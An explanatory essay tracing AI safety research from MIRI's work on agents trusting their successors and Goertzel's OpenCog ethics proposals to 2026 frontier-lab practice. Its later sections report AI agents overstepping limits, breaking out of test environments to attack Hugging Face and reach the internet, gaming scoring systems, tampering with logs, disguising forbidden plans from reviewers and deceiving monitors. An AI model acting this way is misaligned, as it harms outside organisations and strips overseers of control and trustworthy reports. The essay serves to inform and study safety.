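Abram Demski, who had co-written the survey of open problems, announced in August 2024 that he was leaving the Institute, and continued working on tiling elsewhere. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) returned to the question of 2013 with agents that weigh probabilities instead of requiring proofs. They credit the philosopher Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. They tried to show that such agents tile, which Armstrong had not done.

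They define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. An agent tiles if its earlier self trusts its later self in this sense.

Ordinary agents often fail this test. In one example, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10, or $45 on average. But once the coin has come up heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. If it could rewrite itself before the flip, it would become an agent that pays.

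Updateless decision theory avoids this by choosing whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent which chooses its entire policy this way never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its success depends only on how it behaves. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is a plan without it that produces the same outward behaviour and is therefore equally good, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself.

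They found this result unsatisfying because it avoids the original problem, which was about a successor whose decisions A cannot predict. An agent that settles its whole policy in one enormous calculation leaves its later self nothing to decide, so it never has to trust that self.

In a more realistic version of the theory, the agent makes each decision when it comes up, but it can fall into traps. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It wins $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red too and win only $5, so it would have a reason to rewrite itself. To prove that this kind of agent tiles, Demski and colleagues had to assume that such traps don't occur, an assumption they called "bold and unjustifiable". They then tried narrower assumptions,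 presented all the results as sketches, and wrote that tiling theorems "have a long way to go" before they give significant practical advice.

This is real progress on the original question, because it replaces an obstacle with a list of conditions under which trust is possible. But the conditions are strong, and the theorems still concern idealised agents. The theorems also hold for any goal, so an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips can meet the conditions as easily as a kind one.

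### Impossible, unfinished or badly chosen?

Goertzel's 2010 claim remains true in one respect. GOLEM was at least a sketch of a complete system, and the Institute never published a complete design. Its published work was more rigorous than Goertzel's but covered much less. The Institute proved theorems about belief and trust, while Goertzel gave a plausible argument about an entire AI that nobody has the computing resources to run.

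Goertzel also suspected that no generally intelligent system with realistic computing power could ever be proved safe. The Institute's results don't confirm this. Löb's theorem blocks one simple argument for trusting a successor, and researchers found several ways round it, all with drawbacks. Nobody has proved that every method must fail. Even Soares and Yudkowsky are pessimistic about what people can manage at their present level of intelligence, not about what is mathematically possible.

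The view that the work needed more time has better support. The Institute gave two reasons for changing course in 2023: it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had responded to its warnings better than it expected. One reader who commented on the MIRI statement was more hopeful, and thought someone might solve the problem within ten years. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions, and pointed to the physicists of the late nineteenth century, who spent decades looking for the ether until Einstein showed that they had the wrong concepts. This is a fair warning against treating slow progress as proof of failure, but it applies equally to any stalled research programme and gives no way to tell whether a breakthrough is coming.

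Open Philanthropy's advisers tentatively held that the Institute had chosen its problems badly, and later events have mostly supported them. They doubted the choice most for a future in which deep learning produced transformative AI by about 2036. In an autumn 2023 poll that most of the Institute's researchers answered, according to MIRI, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away, or about 2032. The Institute had therefore come to expect advanced AI within the period that the advisers had worried about. The leading systems of the 2020s are neural networks with no identifiable theory T. Their makers test each new version to decide whether to release it, and the Löbian obstacle has never held them up.

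The problem was still a reasonable one to study. An AI that takes over the design of its successors will have to judge them somehow, and tests give much weaker guarantees than the Institute wanted. The Institute's mistake was trying to establish how an ideal agent could trust its descendants before anyone knew what real AIs would be like, with only a small team and, by its own later estimate, perhaps twenty years. Its safety-first position depended on finishing that research before anyone built AGI, and by 2024 it no longer expected this to happen unless governments stopped the builders.

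## How did Goertzel plan to make AGI safe while building it?

In his 2010 post, Goertzel called AGI ethics a "Very Important Problem" but doubted that theory alone would solve it. He proposed four steps for learning from early systems:

1. Build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video-game characters and robot butlers.
2. Study by experiment how these systems behave ethically, as well as how they think.
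3. Use the results to develop a solid theory of intelligence and ethics in AGIs.
4. Let humanity decide what to do next. It might create a superhuman AGI, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard it against dangerous technology.

Goertzel's plan leaves the decision about superhuman AGI until last, but his post contains nothing that would make impatient builders wait for the theory. He also wrote that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, which makes the pause in his fourth step hard to take seriously. Perhaps he thought bad results from an early system would change more minds than an argument could.

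He didn't describe a particular experiment for the second step, but researchers could, for example, teach a robot toddler to share its batteries until it does so in 95 trials out of 100. They could then change one condition at a time, so that the teacher leaves the room, the toddler runs low on power, or the other robot is a stranger. If sharing falls to 40 trials in 100 whenever the teacher leaves, the toddler has mostly learned to please its teacher. A theory good enough for the fourth step would have to predict such results for the next, more intelligent robot before anyone switched it on.

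### How OpenCog was meant to help

Goertzel wanted to do this work with OpenCog, whose design allows an AI to be given values through both explicit programming and teaching by experience. He had already suggested combining the two in an essay from about 2002.

OpenCog stores its knowledge in a network called the Atomspace. Its builders write its main goals into this network explicitly, and the system works out sub-goals for itself. Goertzel and Pitt preferred this design to copying human motivation because people often pursue a different goal from the one they think they are pursuing, and tend to abuse power when nobody oversees them. Human empathy also seems to depend partly on bodily experience, such as a baby's physical contact with its parents, which a robot would not have.

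The system reasons with probabilities. For example, if an agent is 80 per cent sure that a toy belongs to Ann, and 90 per cent sure that taking Ann's toy would upset her, it can conclude that taking the toy has at least a 72 per cent chance of upsetting her. If it takes the toy anyway, its builders can look for the mistaken belief or the goal that outweighed Ann's feelings. They could not easily do this with a large neural network.

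But OpenCog also has implicit goals, which could not be read because they exist only as habitual patterns of activity. Goertzel and Pitt warned that a system with explicit goals might not actually pursue them.

OpenCog would learn ethics mainly from teachers, who would give an agent ethical choices to make and comment on what it did. At first, the agent's goals would lead it to seek the teacher's approval. Parents rely on much the same motive in small children, but it is risky in a machine because an agent that wants approval has no reason to behave well when it is sure nobody will find out.

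### Teaching right and wrong

Goertzel and Pitt made nine proposals for producing AGIs that were "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly". They explained why each should help but seldom said what would count as failure, although the mechanisms suggest some tests.

Two of the proposals concern moral education. The first is to give an AGI the full range of faculties that people use in ethical judgement, which Goertzel and Pitt matched to six kinds of memory. Someone who sees a child being bullied may remember a similar case, feel the child's distress, reason from a principle, or step in out of habit. That person must also notice that the situation calls for a moral response, and weigh that response against their other goals. An AGI with all these faculties could rely on one when another failed. The proposal would fail if the faculties did not work together, for example if an AGI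 could explain why bullying is wrong but didn't notice it happening.

People should then teach the AGI in every way they teach each other, including by example, acting out scenes and explaining their reasons. Teachers must follow their own principles, because the AGI will notice if they don't. In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel similarly wanted an AGI to have a logically coherent set of principles that it had seen at work in its own experience. Goertzel and Pitt planned to have human players teach OpenCog characters in a shared game world, where the characters could also watch the teacher reward or scold others. The lessons would have failed if a character that shared its things in one game kept everything for itself in another game or in a robot's body.

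The lessons also had to suit the AGI's stage of development. Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj had presented a theory of these stages in 2008, at a workshop after AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Their theory combines Lawrence Kohlberg's psychology of moral reasoning, which centres on justice, with Carol Gilligan's, which centres on empathy and relationships.

| Stage | Way of thinking | Treatment of others |
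|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Like an infant or small child | Feels empathy erratically, with no consistent regard for other people's rights or feelings |
| Conventional | Concrete | Understands fairness and the Golden Rule, and empathises mainly with those like itself |
| Mature | Abstract | Uses reason to extend empathy to unfamiliar people, and to decide when to act on it |
| Enlightened | Reflects on itself | Feels compassion for all sentient beings, gives up moral certainty and will revise its deepest beliefs |

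A teacher following this scheme would teach an AGI to share before teaching it about the nature of justice. Researchers could also use the scheme to test whether a system had reached one stage before they made it more powerful.

But the stages come from studies of people, and a machine need not pass through them in the same order. A language model can write a good essay on justice without having shared anything, so a test based on conversation might place it in the mature stage even if it had none of the habits of the earlier ones. According to the scheme, an AGI at the last, enlightened stage would be willing to change its deepest ethical beliefs and would take a thoughtful approach to civil disobedience. These qualities are admirable in a person, but if a superhuman machine disobeyed its makers, they would have no way to tell whether it was enlightened or dangerous.

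### Keeping an AGI's goals steady as it grows

The proposal for stable goals fits badly with the enlightened stage. Goertzel and Pitt wanted a few top-level goals to govern much, but not all, of what an AGI does. They would link each goal to a network of related concepts, so that if somebody removed the goal of helping people, the concepts associated with it would still push the AGI towards helping. One of the top-level goals should be to understand the others better, which would help the AGI balance conflicting goals instead of swinging between them. Researchers would know the method had failed if an AGI's behaviour gradually stopped matching its stated goals.

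Goertzel's later ideas make this failure more likely. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, he wants Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, to pursue explicit goals but also to be an open-ended intelligence, whose goals come and go. He doesn't explain how Hyperon would keep the goals that matter for safety while its other goals change.

Goertzel and Pitt also wanted the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly, with people closely involved. The AGI would have a strong built-in motive to consult humans and other AGIs before changing itself. They noted that this is almost the opposite of "boxing", which means keeping an AI safe by cutting it off from the world. The plan would be failing if the AGI changed itself without asking or, less obviously, if people approved changes they did not understand. If an AGI proposes 1,000 changes a day and its human partners can examine 20, they must either hold it to a fiftieth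 of its possible speed or approve nearly all the changes unread. A competitor that skipped the review would have a very large advantage.

Goertzel and Pitt also proposed building a community of AGIs with similar ethics, an idea they took from Omohundro. The community could correct any member that went wrong. The AGIs would need to understand one another's thoughts, and OpenCog's design included a translation system for this, called Psynese, but nobody had built it yet.

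The protection depends on the AGIs failing separately. Suppose there are 100 of them and each has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong. If the failures are independent, the chance that most of them go wrong is practically zero. But if all 100 learned the same flawed lesson, there may be a 5 per cent chance that they all go wrong, and then none of them will correct the others. AGIs that have similar ethics and share thoughts easily are more likely to fail together. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged a different weakness. Unless the community reacted in time, it could do little about a member that went through a hard takeoff.

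### Whose values should an AGI learn?

Two further proposals were meant to stop an AGI from learning only its builders' values. The first was to connect it closely to the "Global Brain", some futurists' name for the whole network of people, computers and communications. Thousands of players could then teach an AGI at the same time through characters in online worlds. Its builders could give more weight to lessons learned by characters that other players accepted, judging acceptance, for instance, by how often people came back to talk to them. They could also collect people's views about values from surveys and social media.

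This method would have failed if the AGI became popular without becoming good. That is a serious risk, because people also return to those who flatter them, and the chatbots of the 2020s have shown that a system trained on users' approval can easily learn to flatter.

Goertzel and Pitt themselves complained that the Internet lets people avoid anyone who disagrees with them, and that very short messages leave no room for serious argument. They therefore also proposed new tools for deep discussion between people with opposing views, modeled on a method described by Adam Kahane and Peter Senge that helped South Africans end apartheid peacefully. Opponents meet and imagine several possible futures together in great detail, which builds some trust and gets them away from abstract slogans. The results would guide an AGI's top-level goals. An agreement would have failed if large groups felt that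 it left out what mattered most to them. A small meeting can easily reach an agreement that outsiders would reject, and nobody has tried the method with all of humanity.

### Why start early?

The last two proposals are about timing. Goertzel and Pitt wanted AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics to advance together, slowly enough for people to revise their ideas after each new system. They also wanted serious work on AGI to begin as soon as possible. They argued that the same design would progress more slowly on 2012 computers than on later ones, so people who began early would have more time to think between results.

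If computers double in speed every two years, an experiment that takes a month now will take about a day in ten years. A research group that waits until then will get its results thirty times faster, but its ability to understand them won't speed up as much.

The argument for starting early is reasonable if early work mainly produces understanding, but it fails if that work mainly attracts money and competitors, because the whole field then moves faster and the extra time disappears. It also fails if the work does not succeed before fast computers arrive. Goertzel and Pitt feared that people who cared little about ethics would eventually use powerful hardware to rush towards AGI by brute force. In 2012 they saw no danger yet of practical work overtaking ethical theory. Fast computers have since arrived, while OpenCog's developers have had to start again with a new design.

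### Open code and "nasty people"

Another reason Goertzel cared who builds AGI was that he feared bad people more than bad machines. He has long favoured spreading power widely. In 1995, when he was still too young to be eligible, he announced on the web that he would one day run for President of the United States as a "decentralizationist".

Goertzel and Pitt distrusted any elite group that claimed to know what was best for everyone. They pointed out that outsiders can seize a secret project, its leaders can be corrupted, and a member can defect with the results. An open project benefits from what programmers call Linus's law, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and outsiders can find flaws in a published design before anybody builds it. The Institute had helped found OpenCog, but according to Goertzel and Pitt, it preferred closed development by 2012.

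One objection to publishing AGI code is that malicious people can read it too. Goertzel conceded in 2010 that they might use early AGIs for bad ends, or rush to build a superhuman AGI that then did harm of its own accord. He and Pitt answered that plenty of dangerous knowledge is already public, yet terrorists make little use of it because people who join terrorist groups can rarely turn cutting-edge research into working machines. They admitted that they could not estimate how much protection this gives.

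The answer is sensible for most technologies but weak for AGI. It relies on terrorists having few skilled engineers, but an AGI could do a skilled engineer's work. Also, nobody can withdraw code once it is published.

The risk of disaster also grows with the number of groups that hold a copy. If 1,000 groups each have a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 63 per cent. A single secret laboratory might have only a 5 per cent chance of abusing its AGI, but if it did, nobody else would have a comparable system to resist it with. Openness is safer only if the many well-meaning groups can usually stop the few bad ones. This is fairly realistic for attacks on computers, where defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it, but much less so for an engineered disease, which could kill many people before a vaccine was ready.

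Goertzel later extended the argument from open code, which everyone can read and copy, to decentralised control, in which no single owner runs the program. He pursues this through SingularityNET, his project for running AI on a decentralised network, and the ASI Alliance, a related group with its own cryptocurrency token. In 2025 he argued that an AGI governed by thousands or millions of different people is much less likely to have narrow, destructive goals than one owned by a company or an army, and called this approach "technically safer".

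He may be right about the goals, because a company has strong reasons to build an AGI that serves the company. But decentralised technology does not guarantee that many people are in charge. If votes depend on token holdings, a few rich holders can outvote everybody else. Decentralisation also makes the fourth step of his 2010 plan harder. If the early systems gave bad results and humanity chose to pause, someone would have to switch them off, and a network without an owner has nobody with the authority to do that.

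### What has the project produced?

OpenCog has produced research papers and software, but not an artificial toddler. According to *OpenCog Hyperon*, developers used it in a few practical applications, including Grace, a humanoid robot for elderly care. OpenCog handled some of Grace's memory and processing of meaning, while language models generated much of its dialogue. But OpenCog was hard to use and scaled poorly. When developers connected it to a standard deep-learning library, it ran far slower than the neural networks it was supposed to work with. They eventually decided to rebuild it almost from scratch as Hyperon.

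Goertzel also admitted that they had "pretty much failed" to create a large community of volunteers. This weakens his case for openness, because Linus's law depends on many people examining the code. Anyone could read OpenCog's code, but few did, and a small group connected with his own organisations did most of the work on Hyperon.

Hyperon has its own programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are stored in the Atomspace alongside the system's other knowledge. The system can therefore examine and rewrite its own procedures. This could make the system easier for people to inspect, but it also gives it the means to modify itself, which the Institute feared. In October 2023 Hyperon was still at the "pre-alpha" stage, before a first test release, and its developers wrote that it lacked many aspects of general intelligence that one-year-olds have. They planned an alpha version for early 2024,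 along with demonstrations such as an assistant that plays Minecraft. They were also using early versions to organise genetic data from fruit flies bred to live several times longer than normal.

Goertzel published another paper titled *OpenCog Hyperon*, subtitled "A Practical Path to Beneficial AGI and ASI", in the proceedings of the August 2025 AGI conference in Reykjavik. In December, the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC carried a report on his new white paper, which combines Hyperon with a cognitive design called PRIMUS. These publications show that he still believes in the approach, but they describe a design and do not demonstrate that it works.

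The ethical experiments are harder to find. In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt had agents running in a virtual world, with built-in demands for energy, for the company of others, and for certainty, which encouraged them to explore. These agents could have been the first subjects for the second step of the plan. But Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they were mainly studying how the demands interacted and had not chosen them to promote friendliness. Such an agent would have had little reason not to take someone else's energy when its own ran low.

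*OpenCog Hyperon* reports some tests of ethics, but on language models built by others. Goertzel and his colleagues asked GPT-4, Llama and other models to predict ethical decisions in a range of scenarios. The models did better than most individual people at predicting what a highly ethical and benevolent person would do. Goertzel concluded that an AGI would have no trouble learning what ordinary human ethics requires. He thought the hard part would be making it act on this knowledge in everyday life and protecting it from people who try to trick it.

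These results support his old view that machines can pick up human values without a formal definition. He suggested giving Hyperon a language model as a moral "brain lobe". Hyperon would consult it before acting and check the answers with its own logical reasoning. But the tests measured only knowledge, and Goertzel himself said that language models have no morality. His plan called for experiments on how an early AGI behaves when it has goals, teachers and temptations. None of his main accounts of the programme, from 2012, 2023 and 2025, reports such an experiment, and he had not yet run the experiments for his 2026 work on self-repairing goals. The large AI laboratories now do far more of this kind of research, on systems he doesn't expect to become AGI.

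His timetable has slipped as well. In 2010 he estimated that the AGI toddler would arrive between 2013 and 2018. He assumed funding for a full team, so the delay doesn't show that the design was wrong, but in 2023 Hyperon was still less capable than a one-year-old. That year he and his colleagues hoped to reach human-level AGI between 2026 and 2033, and in 2025 he expected it by about 2029.

The 2025 forecast rests on general progress in hardware, software and the AI industry, not on Hyperon alone. It could therefore come true through a system that Goertzel did not help teach, designed by people who ignored all nine of his proposals. He might also have little time to correct any problems. One chapter of his online debate with Liron Shapira, a critic of his optimism, is titled "AGI to Superintelligence — FOOM in a Matter of Months". If the change takes only months, it would leave hardly any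 time to study the first human-level systems, form a theory and consult humanity.

### How much rests on intuition?

At the end of his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel admitted that he could fully argue only that a human-level, benevolent OpenCog was plausible, although his intuition was much stronger.

One reader of the dialogue had assumed that anybody competent enough to build an AGI would also be careful enough to give it the right goals, and was alarmed to conclude that some AI researchers expected good behaviour to emerge even from the wrong ones. Another reader objected that Goertzel had never said good behaviour would obviously emerge. The second reader was right, since Goertzel and Pitt wrote a whole paper on improving the odds of good behaviour and said repeatedly that they could guarantee nothing.

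But they also wrote that it seems impossible to estimate how much the odds would improve, and this is a more serious gap. If each of the nine proposals independently multiplied the odds of a good outcome by 1.3, which is a generous assumption, together they would multiply them by about 10.6. That would raise the chance of success from 50 to about 91 per cent if the odds were even to begin with, but only from 0.1 to about 1 per cent if they were one to a thousand. Whether the proposals are a good plan or a nearly useless one therefore depends on how likely an AGI is to be friendly without them, which Goertzel and the Institute already disagreed about. The experiments in his second step could have helped to settle that disagreement.

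Goertzel told Muehlhauser that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, whereas stopping someone else's project takes a very strong argument or a good deal of hysteria. This accurately describes how societies behave, and it is a fair rule for most research, because a failed project mainly harms the people who chose to work on it. Goertzel can reasonably apply that rule to an artificial toddler, but not to a superhuman AGI, whose failure could kill people who never agreed to the experiment. He accepts this in his own plan, which leaves the decision whether to build one to humanity as a whole.

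## What has developing AI and its safety together produced so far?

Goertzel planned to learn about safety by studying early AGIs, but the large AI companies have done far more of this research than he has, using language models that they also sell to the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep building stronger systems and try to make each one safe, so they have become the main test of developing AI and its safety together.

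### How the companies describe their approach

The companies release a model, watch how it fails in use, and apply what they learn to the next one, a practice OpenAI calls iterative deployment. They also decide in advance which dangerous abilities will require stronger protection, and test new models for those abilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two such levels, High and Critical. The company promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it must have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

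AI companies began publishing policies like this in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve that had published one.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) covers ways to train a model to behave as its makers intend, but it also relies on monitoring and access control to limit the harm if that training fails. The plan therefore depends on people being able to restrain an advanced AI for a while, whereas Yudkowsky advised designers in 2001 to assume that people could not restrain one by force.

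### Where they depart from Goertzel's plan

Goertzel wanted a solid theory of AGI ethics and a decision by humanity before anyone built a superhuman AGI. The companies are moving on to stronger systems without either.

They are also under commercial pressure. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* noted that the company's prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors. Goertzel wanted open code and many owners, but a handful of companies control the leading models.

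Goertzel doesn't expect language models to become AGI, so he could reasonably say that the companies are testing his plan on the wrong systems and that their failures don't count against it. But then he couldn't use their successes to support it either, and in 2025 he cited language models as evidence that machines can learn values.

### AI systems that do safety research

Some of the best results come from using AI to make other AI systems safer. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that, with little human help, made language models less politically biased and less inclined to flatter users. A much larger study followed in August.

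In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents try to correct ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, seeking power, cheating on a task, and giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. Each team had five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents kept trying for up to 48 hours.

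The score measured how much of the fault a method had removed. If training raised a model's honesty on a test from 60 to 90 per cent, it closed 30 of the 40 points to a perfect score, or 75 per cent of the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and then takes a root. Results of 75, 75 and 0 per cent have an ordinary average of 50 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not get a good score by fixing only the easy part of a fault. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

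For all ten faults, the agents' best-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, for almost every fault, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Training against only one test did not produce a general improvement, which is a reason not to judge safety by a single number.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The humans proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20 per cent.

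This comparison favours the agents. The human researchers could not test their ideas and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If every method were equally good and chance moved the scores by about 3 points (one standard deviation), the winner would look about 8 points better than it was. That is too small to explain the 65-point difference, but people would presumably also have done much better with 150 attempts. Even so, the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so a company can afford to try far more ideas with agents.

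In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one brought the early version to 65 per cent on a broad audit of its behaviour, against 72 per cent for the released version, which had gone through all of Anthropic's safety training. The companies hope to have a trusted AI correct a stronger successor in every new generation, and this trial came close to that. But the two models were almost equal in ability, and the early version had already had some safety training.

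A monitor found that agents had cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Usually the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but a few agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. They warn, though, that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and the 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that the monitor caught.

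Another experiment came closer to the problem of supervising an AI more intelligent than its supervisors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used a weak model in place of the human teacher and a stronger one as the pupil. The aim was to get the pupil to perform as well as it could, even though its teacher often gave it wrong answers. If the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right and the pupil could get 80 per cent right with perfect teaching, a method that recovers half of that gap brings the pupil to 70 per cent. Jengar's *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (2026) reports that human researchers recovered 23 per cent of the gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 per cent in five days, for about $18,000. In the example, the humans' result would bring the pupil to 64.6 per cent and Claude's would bring it to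 79.4 per cent.

All these tasks had a score that showed the agents whether they were succeeding. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of safety research is too vague to score and hard for people to check. If automated researchers fail to find a way to make the next AI safe, everyone will know. But if their work contains a serious mistake that neither people nor AIs notice, the company will build the next AI in the false belief that it is safe. This could happen even if none of the automated researchers is dishonest. Yudkowsky gave much the same warning in 2006.

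Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. They also expect some dangerous faults to appear only when an AI works by itself for days, which would make every experiment slow. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability, because gains in capability are usually easier to detect than gains in safety. The agents also haven't produced the theory Goertzel wanted, since their training methods work on known faults and don't predict new ones.

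### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in supposedly isolated computer environments. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found. About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. In its full report (August 2026), METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files and found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

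The agents were apparently trying to do well in the test. OpenAI had reported that they broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, while METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Either way, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they did it as a means to a different end. Muehlhauser had predicted in 2012 that capable planners would do this. The attack is the best real example so far of a convergent instrumental goal. The agents' aim was petty, and the attack doesn't show that they wished to harm people.

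The incident also counts against Goertzel and Pitt's idea that a community of AGIs would correct its own members. The attack went ahead even though some 500 agents did not join it. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* pointed out that at least one agent recognised another's activity as malicious and refused to take part. The agents had no training as a moral community, so this is not a full test of the idea. But a study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* likewise found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

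A developer has to notice its systems' failures before it can learn from them, and OpenAI was slow to notice this one. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI let outsiders examine what had happened. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at its offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's reprint of the report (2026). They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. One LessWrong reader still objected to the company's restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and independence that American air-crash investigators have. METR called for companies to log all such incidents and have independent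 researchers study the worst ones, including the "motives" behind them and how training had produced those motives.

METR had documented dozens of other incidents of this kind across all the major AI companies. In July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

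### Can people still follow what the models are thinking?

After July, OpenAI extended its monitoring to most of the places where its strongest models work. The company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that monitoring depends on how clearly a model's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing. If a model writes that it is about to cheat, a monitor can catch it easily, but otherwise the monitor has only the model's actions to go on.

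OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to the Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026). This is a serious problem for developing AI and its safety together, because companies would become less able to follow their systems' reasoning just as the systems became dangerous.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen sources told Axios the gap between the power of AI and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast. The most advanced internal models reportedly gave deceptive explanations meant to satisfy human monitors, according to Daily Sabah's summary of the investigation, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. One researcher told Axios that models more intelligent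 than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

Reports from anonymous employees are weaker evidence than an experiment, and Axios may have heard mostly from those who were worried. But its sources work with models that outsiders can't examine, and their account fits OpenAI's own finding. Some of them thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

### Pauses and withheld models

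Both companies slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026.

| When | Company | What it delayed | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
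| From September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back in mid-November |
| From November | Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI used the August pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* linked the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra had reached that level. Two days later, the company began releasing the model to a limited set of customers.

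The August improvements did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training got limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by IT之家. The company then cut the training of these models off from the live internet and had teams of its own AI agents try to break out. The agents found unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. By then a wider review of its models' activity was under way, and by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

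OpenAI reacted much faster to the second escape, but it had not learned enough from the first to prevent it. It has since built a system that can stop all output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. Such an order requires central control, which Goertzel's decentralised network would lack.

Outside checks have remained limited. During a trial review, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it uses, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

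OpenAI gave up more by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had planned to release the model in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Keeping a model inside a company does not make it safe, as an Anthropic spokesperson pointed out to Axios, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also inside a company.

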